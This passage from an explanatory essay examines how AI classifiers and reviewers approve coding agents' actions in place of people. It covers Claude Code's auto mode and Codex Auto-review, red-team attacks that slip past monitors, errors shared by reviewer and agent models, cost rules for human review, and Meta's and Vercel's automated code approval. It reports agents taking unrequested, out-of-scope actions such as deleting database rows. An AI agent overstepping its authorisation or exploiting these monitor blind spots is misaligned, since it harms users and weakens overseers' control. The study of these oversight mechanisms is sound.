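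Using a more capable model as the checker did not make up for leaving out that sentence. With the original requests, the stronger model missed 82 of Codex's 84 out-of-scope actions, while the standard one missed 77. For Claude Code, the stronger model missed 1 of 24, compared with 10 for the standard one, but only because it declined to answer in the second stage, which the product counts as a block. It also wrongly held 134 of 224 authorised actions from another set of tasks, compared with 23 for the standard model.

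Yang and colleagues wrote the added sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so the sentences were complete and correct, whereas a busy engineer will often leave something out. Still, the experiment suggests that part of the problem lies in the request rather than the classifier. If the user has not said what is allowed, the safe response is to ask, but auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

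### Evidence since the launch

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from May and June 2026, serious unrequested harm was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database. The gap remained at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison could be distorted because users chose their own mode, and also because of how sessions were flagged. If Anthropic's safety systems flag auto mode sessions more readily for harmless reasons, a smaller share of the flagged sessions will be harmful even if the classifier prevents nothing. The result supports auto mode but cannot show how much harm it prevents.

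Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier more aggressively by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after seeing some of the successful attacks, and Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. On the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on withheld attacks suggests that Anthropic's changes also work against attacks it had not seen. However, the attacks were more malicious than the ordinary mistakes of an agent trying to help, so the 7% does not replace the earlier 17%.

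Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar system, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox, a confined environment where it can edit certain folders and run local commands but cannot normally reach the internet. Nobody reviews its actions inside the sandbox. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate AI agent decides whether to allow it.

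*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

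The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. Trębacz and colleagues present the second figure as a measure of convenience, and it is weak evidence of safety. People approve nearly everything, so some of the reviewer's refusals in the remaining 0.9% may have been correct.

Codex's reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the agent's commands with their results, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up without changing anything. Command results can matter a great deal. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, an instruction to cancel a job often contained only a number, and the job's owner appeared only in an earlier result. When the user's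 limits were spelled out, a common checking procedure run on several models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without those results and 4% with them. When the limits were missing, command results did not reduce misses overall.

Auto-review also weighs permission differently. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one that the user has sufficiently authorised. Yang and colleagues found a weakness in how the reviewer combined the two judgments. Even after they had stated the limits, it approved 16 of the 30 medium-risk actions that it rated as poorly authorised, though it blocked all 46 such actions that it rated high-risk. It usually approved the medium-risk actions because it considered their impact limited, but a colleague whose files an agent deletes may object even if the reviewer considers the damage small.

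The agent's turn ends after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. OpenAI lets a user approve one refused action for one retry, but the reviewer examines the retry and may refuse it again. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review does not guarantee security and would not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### When the reviewer shares the agent's mistakes

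In both products, the model that reviews an agent's actions usually comes from the same company as the model running the agent. If both misunderstand an instruction such as "clean up old branches" in the same way, the reviewer will approve the agent's mistake. This is the main objection to approval by a model, and it would hold even if the reviewer caught most of the dangerous commands that a researcher invented to test it.

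Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies, so the problem may get worse as models improve. However, some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which would produce some agreement between people too.

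*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. With errors this correlated, asking all three models adds little to asking one.

Other experiments are closer to reviewing because one model had to check another's answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family of models. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked answers to questions about medical images and also accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models'. They did not know which model had written each answer, so the likely cause is that they found the same wrong reasoning convincing twice.

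Yet models can often find flaws in their own code. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers gave models 89 pieces of their own code that contained proven security flaws, and the models recognised 70 as vulnerable. All the code was flawed, so the test did not measure how often they raise false alarms. In a very small test, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) found that Claude caught all five ordinary bugs planted in code by a model of its own family, but its catch rate ranged from 0% to 100% on bugs that, like the stale permission, only someone with unstated knowledge of the business would recognise.

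These experiments used exam questions, forecasts, images and short pieces of code. A direct test would plant known flaws in realistic work and compare reviewers built on the same model as the author with reviewers built on other models. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes such a test for code changes and notes that public records rarely show which model wrote or reviewed a change. Until someone runs a direct test, the size of the effect on approval decisions remains uncertain.

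An AI reviewer can also be misled by mistakes in other software's output. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models look for security flaws in code using an automated analysis tool's notes, some of which were deliberately false. False assurances that a safety check existed lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False claims that a check was missing did no significant damage, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. This pattern resembles automation bias in people. Checking each of the tool's claims separately before the final judgment raised one model's accuracy by 12 points, but a second model's gain was smaller and not significant.

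### Making the reviewer more independent

Withholding the agent's explanations from the reviewer removes one way for a mistake to spread, and starting the reviewer in a new conversation removes another. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models failed to report a risky action more often when it appeared as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when they saw the same action in a new one. Merely telling a model that the action was its own did not produce the bias. Auto mode and Auto-review both make the decision in a separate request, which should avoid this problem. A separate request cannot correct assumptions that both models learned in training, so a reviewer that interprets "old branches" the same way as the agent can make the same mistake without seeing the agent's explanation.

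A model from another company is less likely to share those assumptions. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that checking became more reliable as the two models became less alike. The results from Kim and colleagues suggest that this benefit has limits. Switching reviewers also can't supply a fact that none of the models has. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, a panel of four models from three families still had catch rates ranging from 0% to 100% on the bugs that required unstated knowledge.

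Fixed rules do not depend on a model's judgment. In Claude Code, a company can block certain commands in every mode, or require a person's approval before they run. These rules also remain in force when Claude Code shortens a long session, whereas the classifier can lose an instruction given in conversation. But a rule covers only what its author foresaw. The medical company could require a person's approval for every command that changes its patient database, but the engineer would then have to answer a prompt even for harmless changes.

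## Setting the threshold between automated and human approval

Companies that keep some human approval need a way to decide when a review is worthwhile. They usually start by comparing the harm the review would prevent with its cost.

### The cost rule

Let q_a be the chance that a case is harmful and gets through automated approval, and q_h the chance that it is harmful and gets through human approval. Each is the chance of harm multiplied by the share of harmful cases that the approver misses. L is the loss when a harmful case gets through, and c is the cost of human review, including delay. If the software costs almost nothing to run, automated approval has an expected cost of q_a × L, while human approval costs q_h × L + c. The company should automate when

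(q_a − q_h) × L ≤ c

Suppose that out of every 10,000 changes of some kind, 9 would be harmful and get past the software, while 8 would be harmful and get past a human reviewer. Human review would then stop one more harmful change per 10,000. If each review costs $50, the company pays $500,000 to stop that one change, which is worthwhile only if a harmful change costs more than $500,000 on average. A misplaced button costs far less, but a leak of patient records might cost far more.

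If the software misses no more than the reviewer, the left side is zero or negative, and the rule favours automation however large the loss. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests this can happen, since the classifier caught far more of them than the testers did. A company can also require both approvals. In that case, q_h is the chance that a harmful case gets past both the software and the person, and c should be weighed only against the additional harmful cases the person catches.

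The idea is much older than AI agents. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow, who had worked on machines that recognise printed characters, set out the best rule for when such a machine should decline to decide. It should pass a case on when the expected loss from its own answer is at least as large as the loss from passing the case on. If an error carries a loss of 1 and passing a case on carries a loss of 0.2, the machine should answer only when its answer is more than 80% likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the machine doesn't need to distinguish a probability of 88% from one of 96%, because both are high enough. Similarly, a company doesn't need to know L exactly if it can tell whether L is above or below $500,000.

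Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every case referred to a human reviewer. It matches the cost rule if the reviewer never makes a mistake (q_h = 0). Reviewers do make mistakes, and make more when they are overloaded, so the calculation has to include their workload.

### When reviewers have fewer cases

Suppose a company has 10,000 changes, of which 100 are harmful. It sorts 8,000 changes into a low-risk group, which contains 8 of the harmful ones. The other 2,000 contain the remaining 92. When people review every change, they catch 20% of the harmful ones in each group.

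| | Missed among the 2,000 | Missed among the 8,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything and catch 20% | 73.6 | 6.4 | 80 |
| People review the 2,000 and catch 50%; software catches 50% of the rest | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| People review the 2,000 and catch 50%; software catches nothing | 46 | 8 | 54 |
| People review the 2,000 and still catch 20%; software catches 10% | 73.6 | 7.2 | 80.8 |

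Splitting approvals between software and human reviewers can cut the number of harmful approvals from 80 to 50. The reviewers' improvement on the 2,000 riskier changes prevents 27.6 harmful approvals, while the software's better performance on the other 8,000 prevents only 2.4. The company is better off even if the software catches nothing, provided that people review the riskier changes more carefully. If the reviewers don't improve and the software catches only 10% of harmful changes, the gain disappears.

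Reviewers should do somewhat better, because harmful changes make up 4.6% of what they now see, compared with 1% before, which should weaken the rare-target effect. If the review budget stays the same, they also have five times as long for each change. But a company that automates 80% of its approvals may instead cut the review budget by 80%, leaving its reviewers as rushed as before. The design of the approval screen also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared approval screens and found that participants approved 55% of unsafe requests with a plain prompt and 24.2% with a screen that spelled out the consequences.

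The last row also shows that the cost rule can lead to a less safe arrangement. Automation lets through 0.8 more harmful changes among the 8,000, the same difference of 1 in 10,000 as before, but it saves 8,000 reviews worth $400,000. Automation saves money overall as long as a harmful change costs less than $500,000, although users are slightly worse off.

### Learning to defer

So far a whole group of changes has gone to one approver, but a machine-learning method called learning to defer chooses the approver case by case. Researchers train a model on past cases for which they have both the right answer and a particular expert's answer. The model learns to do the task and to predict where the expert does better. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) explain in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that the best policy is to pass a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely as the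 model to be right. The cost rule gives the same policy when review is free and all mistakes are equally bad.

Most versions assume that the expert's reliability stays the same over time. Mou and colleagues let the model learn how an expert's accuracy changes over time and, where feedback is available, whether recent answers were correct. One test used the accuracy of a real image annotator, which dropped sharply after about 30 of 50 images. The person and model together were 90.4% accurate with the usual method and 93.7% accurate with the new one. When the researchers replayed the real answers of three annotators, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance. Their tests on X-rays and hate speech used simulated experts.

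Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead count how many cases a person has already handled. Their system may keep a hard case away from someone too tired to judge it well. It outperformed methods that ignored fatigue, but the fatigue was again simulated. In code review, this approach lets more changes through without human review as reviewers tire. If the system overestimates their fatigue or its own accuracy, it reduces human oversight for no good reason. A company could instead let the change wait until morning, an option these models do not consider.

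Having either a person or a machine decide each case alone can also waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a case where the person and the machine each see half of the relevant facts. Each alone is right half the time, and no way of dividing the cases between them improves on that, but a predictor with both sets of facts is right more often. For the twelve-line permissions change, the software might prompt someone in the records department to say whether a doctor may keep access for ten minutes after losing permission. The answer would settle the matter without anyone in that department having to read code.

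### The cost of a queue

A fixed price of $50 leaves out the delay that each review causes for the cases behind it. In the model in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), a case goes to a person when the expected cost of an automated error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the additional waiting it causes, now and later, so the threshold changes with the backlog.

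Suppose that a reviewer's time costs $50 per change and each hour of waiting costs $5. If a change would wait 20 hours, its review costs $150, not counting the delay to others. With a difference of 1 in 10,000 between the approvers, the wait raises the break-even loss from $500,000 to $1.5 million. That higher threshold may be right for tonight, when the queue and staff are fixed. But over a year the company chooses how many reviewers to employ, and if the threshold could rise without limit as waits grew, the company that had invested the least in review would automate the most.

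In the setting Saketos and colleagues study, the company finds out whether the software was right only when a person reviews the case. If the software happens to do well on the first few cases of some kind, the company may stop sending such cases for review and then never learn that the early results were luck. Their algorithm avoids this by assuming the lowest accuracy that is still plausible until enough reviews have come in. They assume that reviewers are always right, so a real company would also have to allow for reviewers' mistakes.

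### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

These rules use estimated probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when those estimates are wrong. Some newer methods set the threshold using cases with known answers instead of relying on the model's confidence scores, and they guarantee a maximum error rate under certain assumptions.

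Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed such a method for AI judges, which are language models that evaluate other models' output. The judge gives a verdict only when it is confident enough and otherwise passes the case on, which is called selective evaluation. To set the confidence threshold, the researchers start by trusting only the judge's most confident verdicts and count how often these disagree with people's. They calculate how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be, given the small sample. Then they lower the threshold step by step and stop before that upper limit exceeds the target.

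They tested this on choosing the better of two summaries, with 500 known cases and a target of 90% agreement with people. The method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials, and the judges decided 55.7% of the cases. When they used GPT-4's observed error rate with no allowance for chance, they met the target in only 47.5% of trials. The models are now old, but the statistics do not depend on which model is the judge. More recently, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) found error rates at or below the target in every configuration, though it left graded and subjective judgments to future work.

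The main weakness for software approval is that Jung and colleagues guarantee only agreement with people. If human reviewers approve most harmful changes, an AI that agrees with them will do the same. The known cases would therefore have to come from investigated incidents or planted flaws instead of ordinary approvals. *CS-WCP* (2026), which develops a related method, warns that its guarantee does not show that a judge is accurate or suitable for autonomous decisions.

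Conformal risk control, a related technique, can limit q_a directly. Someone checks n cases and counts the k harmful ones that a given threshold would let through. The company then picks the loosest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no higher than its limit. Even if k is zero, the method cannot guarantee a rate below 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 1% requires at least 99 checked cases and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999. Jung and colleagues' stricter guarantee would need about 23,000 cases without an error to establish the 1 in 10,000 limit with 90% confidence.

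An average failure rate can also hide a much higher rate among dangerous cases. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that change the details of an AI agent's actions, such as the account that receives a payment. Recipients, accounts and similar fields made up about 12% of the details, so an overall failure limit of 1% could allow a rate of about 8% among them. The paper therefore sets a separate limit for each type of field. This worked for recipients and accounts, but passwords and other credentials were too rare for a useful limit. With at most 22 checked examples at a time, the lowest limit the method could guarantee for them averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. Changes to a hospital's permissions service might be just as rare.

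A guarantee may also require people to review more cases than a company had hoped. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that if a model is wrong in a share μ of all cases and the company wants an error rate of at most α among those it automates, it must send at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all cases to human reviewers. A model that is wrong 24% of the time must send at least 15.6% to reach 10%, even with a confidence score so good that reviewers receive only cases the model got wrong. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, task, score and target, and the most successful variant of the method could certify only 80. All of these methods assume that future cases resemble the checked ones, and Kotte's missed its target in 14 of 16 transfers to different data.

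### How often an agent should ask

An agent's task has many steps, so a company also has to decide when during the task to involve a person. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35%. Checking after every step is tedious, but checking only at the end can mean redoing everything after an early mistake.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculate the best moments to ask a person to confirm the work so far in *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. For each possible next checkpoint, they add the time a person needs to confirm the result to the expected time for finding an error and redoing the steps after it. Their model assumes that one wrong step spoils all the following ones, and that a person who notices a problem goes back to the last approved step and searches forward for the error.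 An algorithm then works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest expected total time.

In an experiment with 48 people and simulated agents, this schedule reduced the average time per task by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. Tasks took about 29% less time when the error came early but 4.5% more when it came late. Six of every seven tasks contained an error, so the benefit would probably be smaller with a more reliable agent. In the model, people also recognise an error when they reach it, but in the researchers' preliminary study participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

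The only loss in the model is time, so deleting a live database counts as no worse than any other mistake that takes equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions might include mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is thought to be.

### Where the cost rule fails

Few companies know L, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) makes this criticism of cost-based methods generally. A company can avoid estimating L by setting its threshold as a percentile of a risk score. Adams and colleagues report that Meta did this when it relaxed its limit from the 25th to the 50th percentile. But any threshold still trades harm against review time, and without a figure for L, nobody can debate whether the trade is good.

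The probabilities are hard to measure too. A trial would need about 1.3 million changes in each group to reliably distinguish 9 harmful approvals in 10,000 from 8. Planting flaws allows a much smaller trial, but it measures only how often each approver misses that kind of flaw. The company must still estimate how common such flaws are.

Averages are a poor guide when a single loss could be ruinous. If a company makes a million changes a year, and automating approval adds a 1 in 10 million chance per change of a $400 million disaster, the expected loss is $40 per change. A human review costs $50, so comparing average costs favors automation. The company would save $50 million a year but accept an almost 10% chance each year of a loss that might bankrupt it. Averages also miss harm that can't be reversed, since later savings don't restore the privacy of patients whose records leak.

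The rule also treats each case separately, while software can repeat one mistake thousands of times. Suppose a codemod makes the same edit in 10,000 places and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a flaw that a person would catch but the software would not. Reviewing the codemod once for $50 is worthwhile if each bad edit would cost more than $50. If each edit were judged separately, the same review would seem worthwhile only if a bad edit would cost more than $500,000. Harm may also grow faster than the number of errors. For example, a hospital that loses its records system can send patients elsewhere, unless the neighbouring hospitals have lost theirs too. Some harm appears only when several steps combine. Hossain and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed to send files to an auditor but has filled the file with data that the user said to leave out.

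Finally, the company saves the $50 while someone else may suffer the loss. If it counts only fines and lost customers, it sets L too low. Even if it counts the patients' losses in full, the rule allows a large harm to a few people whenever the savings for others add up to more. The patients did not agree to that exchange and may get nothing from it.

### Fixed exclusions

These failures are the argument for fixed exclusions, which are categories of cases that always need a person's approval, whatever their risk score. Plausible candidates are irreversible deletions, changes to who can see sensitive records, and changes to the approval software itself, where one mistake can affect every later decision. With an exclusion, the company does not have to put a price on a leaked medical record or estimate a probability from 22 examples. It can also define an exclusion by the part of the system a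 change touches, so an exclusion for the permissions service would have covered the twelve-line edit, however its author described it.

Excluding a change from automated approval achieves little if the person who approves it doesn't understand it. It could increase harm if human approval replaced an automated check that caught more. Human review should therefore be required in addition to the automated checks, and the reviewer needs the time and knowledge to do it properly. The list of exclusions also has to stay short. If it covers half of all changes, reviewers will again have too much to read and may again catch only 20%.

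The strongest objection is that delay can harm the people an exclusion is meant to protect. Suppose a hole in the permissions service exposes patient records and causes an expected $20,000 of harm each day. Waiting three days for a reviewer to approve the fix then costs about $60,000. If the reviewer lowers the chance of a harmful approval by 1 in 10,000, the wait is justified only if a bad fix would cost more than about $600 million. A company can shorten the wait by keeping a qualified reviewer on call for urgent cases. It can also let software block access to the records immediately, but in a hospital this can be dangerous because a doctor may need them to treat a patient.

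## Approving code changes without a human reviewer

Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) system approves code changes using a risk threshold and fixed exclusions. By the time Adams and colleagues described it in 2026, it had reviewed more than half a million changes, up to 25,000 in a single day.

### How RADAR decides

RADAR first identifies who or what wrote the change. The author may be a person, a codemod that repeats one edit in many places, or RACER, Meta's tool for giving routine coding jobs to an AI agent. RACER works from runbooks, each a prepared prompt for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. At the time of the study, about 3,000 RACER changes entered Meta's shared code each week, 59% of them without any human revision.

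Even if a change has a low risk score, a person must approve it if it affects open-source code, code that already requires extra reviews, or code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on financial reporting. If a person wrote the change, RADAR also checks the author. Interns must have been at the company for at least 60 days, and every author must be covered by an on-call rota so that someone is on duty if the change breaks something.

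RADAR then compares the change's risk score with a limit. By default, a change written by a person must be among the safest 5%. The limit is 20% for most AI tools and 50% for runbooks with a strong safety record. Being strictest with people makes sense because a person can change anything, while a runbook does one kind of job over and over. Each part of Meta can set its own limits. One has made them so loose for automated authors that the score hardly matters and the AI reviewer decides.

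The AI reviewer is a language model that reads the code and sorts each edit into categories. Formatting, documentation, extra tests and the removal of unused code count as safe. Logic errors, security holes and large structural changes count as risks, and a single risk sends the whole change to a person. The model approves a change only if it finds no risk and reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues do not report how often the model is right when it gives an 8, so the threshold shows that Meta is selective but not how accurate the approvals are.

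The change must also pass its automatic tests. If an automated tool wrote it, RADAR waits for a set time before releasing it, and a person can reject it during that delay. If a person wrote it, the author can release it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards, unless the change also passes a stricter check. The author can always ask for a human reviewer instead.

The twelve-line permissions change would probably not qualify for automated approval at Meta. Because an engineer wrote it, it would have to score among the safest 5% of changes, which is unlikely for a service that controls access to medical records. At a company with looser limits, approval would depend on whether the AI reviewer flagged ten minutes of stale access as a problem. A delay would help only if someone read the code during it.

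### Where the risk score comes from

Meta first used the score to relax code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when the company had stopped almost all releases to avoid outages. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to calculate it. The older is a statistical formula that uses about a dozen facts, including the number of files changed, the author's experience and whether the same files had caused incidents before. The newer is a language model that Meta trained on past changes, each marked 1 if it had caused an incident and 0 if it had not. The score is the probability the model gives to the answer "1" after reading a new change's title, test plan and code.

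The researchers tested the model and the formula on 181,052 later changes, of which 305 (0.17%) had caused an incident. The tenth of changes that the model rated riskiest included 42.3% of those 305, compared with 27.9% for the formula's riskiest tenth. For the riskiest half, the figures were 88.5% and 84.6%. The model's advantage over the formula was therefore much larger for the riskiest tenth than for the riskiest half, and Meta uses the division into halves for its trusted runbooks.

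Both methods learn from incidents that somebody noticed and traced to a change. Meta counts serious privacy and security problems as incidents, but an unnoticed flaw like the stale permission would appear in the training data as harmless.

Human reviewers also learn little from the score about what to look for. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's attempt to highlight the parts of a change that had most influenced the model. Two highlighted blocks made up about a quarter of each change on average, and included the lines responsible for an outage in 53.85% of the cases tested. Of the 55 responses from engineers, 48 were negative, partly because the tool highlighted test files and standard code. Few people responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so. Still, a reviewer who receives a high-risk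 change may have to find the danger unaided.

### Approving a class of changes

Meta approves some codemods once, as a class, and their changes then skip both the risk score and the AI reviewer. A reviewer can tell from the codemod what it will do in every file, so reading each result would add little. But a reviewer who approves the prompt "simplify this function" cannot know what a language model will write, so RADAR judges each result separately.

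A similar approach can make sense for updates to shared code. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes an AI approval system at Rewind, a company that backs up business data. When Rewind releases a new version of an internal library, dozens of programs each need a one-line change to use it. Developers have already tested the library by then, so reviewing every change mostly repeats work.

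The same edit can have different effects in different programs. Suppose a codemod replaces an old clock function with one that returns Greenwich time. This may be correct in thousands of programs, but a program that schedules medication could now be an hour off. The person who approved the codemod has probably never read that program. Before approving a class of edits, a company has to ask whether the surrounding code could change an edit's effect, and whether each program's tests would catch it.

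RADAR reviews each change from RACER's runbooks individually, but a runbook qualifies only if its record over the previous 60 days shows no incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people and a minimum number of released changes. An incident thus disqualifies a runbook for 60 days, and Meta can also ban one permanently. Daily caps of 10 to 2,000 changes limit how much damage a runbook can do before anyone notices a problem.

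A record without incidents can mean very little when incidents are so rare. A runbook that releases 10 changes a day releases 600 in 60 days. At the ordinary incident rate of 0.17%, it would have about a 36% chance of causing none in that time. It would need about 1,800 changes without an incident to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than average. Reverts are more common than incidents, so they give an earlier warning. Human rejections become less informative after a runbook qualifies, because people then read fewer of its changes.

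The record also loses value if the model behind a runbook changes. Stark (2026) explains in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* that Ona, which sells tools for AI coding agents, treats a new AI model as a change to its approval policy that a senior manager must approve. This rule is sensible even if the new model is better on average, because it may make different mistakes. A person at Ona still clicks the button to merge each change, but the AI's review may be the only one.

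### What half a million changes show

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it released were reverted at one third the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. Statistical tests make chance an unlikely explanation. But the comparison does not show that automated approval is safer than human approval, because RADAR gets the safest changes.

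The earlier data from Abreu and colleagues show roughly how much this matters. The table splits their 181,052 changes at the middle of the language model's risk score.

| | Changes | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer half | 90,526 | 35 | 0.04% |
| Riskier half | 90,526 | 270 | 0.30% |

The safer half of the changes caused incidents at about one eighth the rate of the riskier half. This difference can't be due to who approved the changes, because Meta's engineers reviewed each other's code in both halves. A program that approved every change in the safer half without reading it could have looked several times safer than the people who reviewed the rest.

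RADAR selects changes more strictly than this. It often uses a limit below 50%, excludes sensitive code and favours kinds of change that rarely break anything. It also stops approving changes from a runbook that has caused an incident. Either these rules or the AI reviewer could account for most of the remaining gap between one eighth and one fiftieth, but the published figures don't show which.

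Automation also makes human review look worse by comparison. If software approves the safer half of changes, the incident rate among those people approve rises from 0.17% to 0.30%, even if reviewers are as careful as before and the company has no additional incidents.

Meta's calculation may also make RADAR look safer than it is. Meta divided by all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including 203,570 that RADAR did not release. Some of those may never have been released, so they could not have caused an incident. If none of them were, the revert rate among the changes RADAR released would be just over half that of other changes, and the incident rate about one thirty-first.

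Meta's results still support automation on grounds of cost. If other changes cause incidents at the 0.17% rate in the earlier data, one fiftieth of that rate means about 18 incidents among all the changes RADAR reviewed. If people had reviewed the 331,720 released changes at an assumed $50 each and prevented all 18 incidents, the reviews would have cost about $16.6 million, or more than $900,000 per incident. Real reviewers would have missed some, making the cost per prevented incident even higher. This argument holds even if the AI is no better than a person, as long as the changes rarely cause harm, which careful selection can achieve.

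According to a footnote in the paper, experts examined all the incidents and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", which probably means they thought a reviewer would have missed them too. If so, human review would have prevented none of them, but this judgment was made within the company and after the event. The cost argument also covers only incidents that Meta noticed, and a single incident could cost far more than $900,000.

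### Two numbers that cannot be checked

Adams and colleagues also conclude that relaxing the risk limit from the 25th to the 50th percentile let RADAR approve more changes without making releases less safe. They report that RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes after the relaxation, but they don't give the approval rate before it or separate incident and revert rates for the two periods. A looser limit would be expected to let more changes through, so the important measure is how much harm came from the changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles. An average that includes all the safer changes could hide that harm.

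The paper reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. If the figure means that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, the reduction would be about 77%. The paper also reports that review time fell by 35%, but this may be partly because RADAR handled simpler changes.

### Vercel's trial

Vercel, a company that hosts websites, tested automated approval in stages and published more of its numbers. Its *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, from April 2026, covers code that includes the company's public website, sign-up process and customer dashboards. A language model reads each pull request and labels it high-risk or low-risk. Changes to security, payments, data integrity or infrastructure should be high-risk, while changes to styling, documentation and tests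 should be low-risk. Whatever the label, a person must approve any change that affects 100 or more files or certain protected parts of the code.

The trial began with the model silently labelling every change. The labels had no effect, and for about three weeks Vercel compared them with its own judgment and improved the instructions. In the next phase, the model's explanation for its label appeared on each pull request, and engineers could report mistakes. A low-risk label counted as approval only in the last phase, when engineers could still ask a colleague for a review.

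Before starting the trial, Vercel decided to end it if engineers reverted more than 5.1% of changes (three times the usual 1.7%), if they had to restore an earlier version of the live software more than 7.2 times a week, or if the team turned against the system. Setting limits in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. But the limit on reverts was lenient. Engineers reverted only 0.39% of the low-risk changes that people had reviewed, so the unreviewed ones could have been reverted 13 times as often without reaching 5.1%.

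Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that people reviewed. Vercel calculates that the true revert rate for unreviewed changes was probably no higher than 0.6%. The difference between the groups is weak evidence that review affected reverts, because if it had no effect, both reverts would still have been in the reviewed group about 19% of the time.

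Engineers also chose which of their changes to have reviewed. An engineer who feels unsure about a change has more reason to ask a colleague for a review, so the reviewed group may have contained harder work. A proper control group, which is what Vercel calls the reviewed changes, would require reviews to be assigned at random. The sample is also too small to show much about serious harm. At Meta's ordinary incident rate of 0.17%, 671 changes would cause about one incident.

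The model failed to flag 7% of data-integrity changes and 8% of security changes as high-risk, and these could go ahead without human review unless a fixed rule caught them. Vercel says it tuned the model to favor unnecessary reviews over missed risks, yet the model labels a change low-risk when it finds no evidence of risk in the code. This is a poor default for cases like the permissions change, where the code itself looks sound.

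One change caused an incident during the trial by altering how the website redirected visitors. The model had labelled it high-risk, and a person reviewed and approved it. In Vercel's view, "the classifier caught the dangerous change, but the human let it through". The case shows that human approval doesn't guarantee that a change is safe. However, the model had only recognised a kind of change that needs care, which is much easier than finding the flaw, which the reviewer failed to do.

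Much of the case for automation depends on reviewers using the time they save, and Vercel also reports how the remaining human reviews changed. The average reviewer went from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5. Large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7, and the share of reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. The high-risk labels may have prompted some of those concerns, and Vercel does not say how many were justified. The share of high-risk changes that people approved with hardly any review stayed at about 12%, so a lighter workload did not make everyone more careful.

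### Revert rates by author

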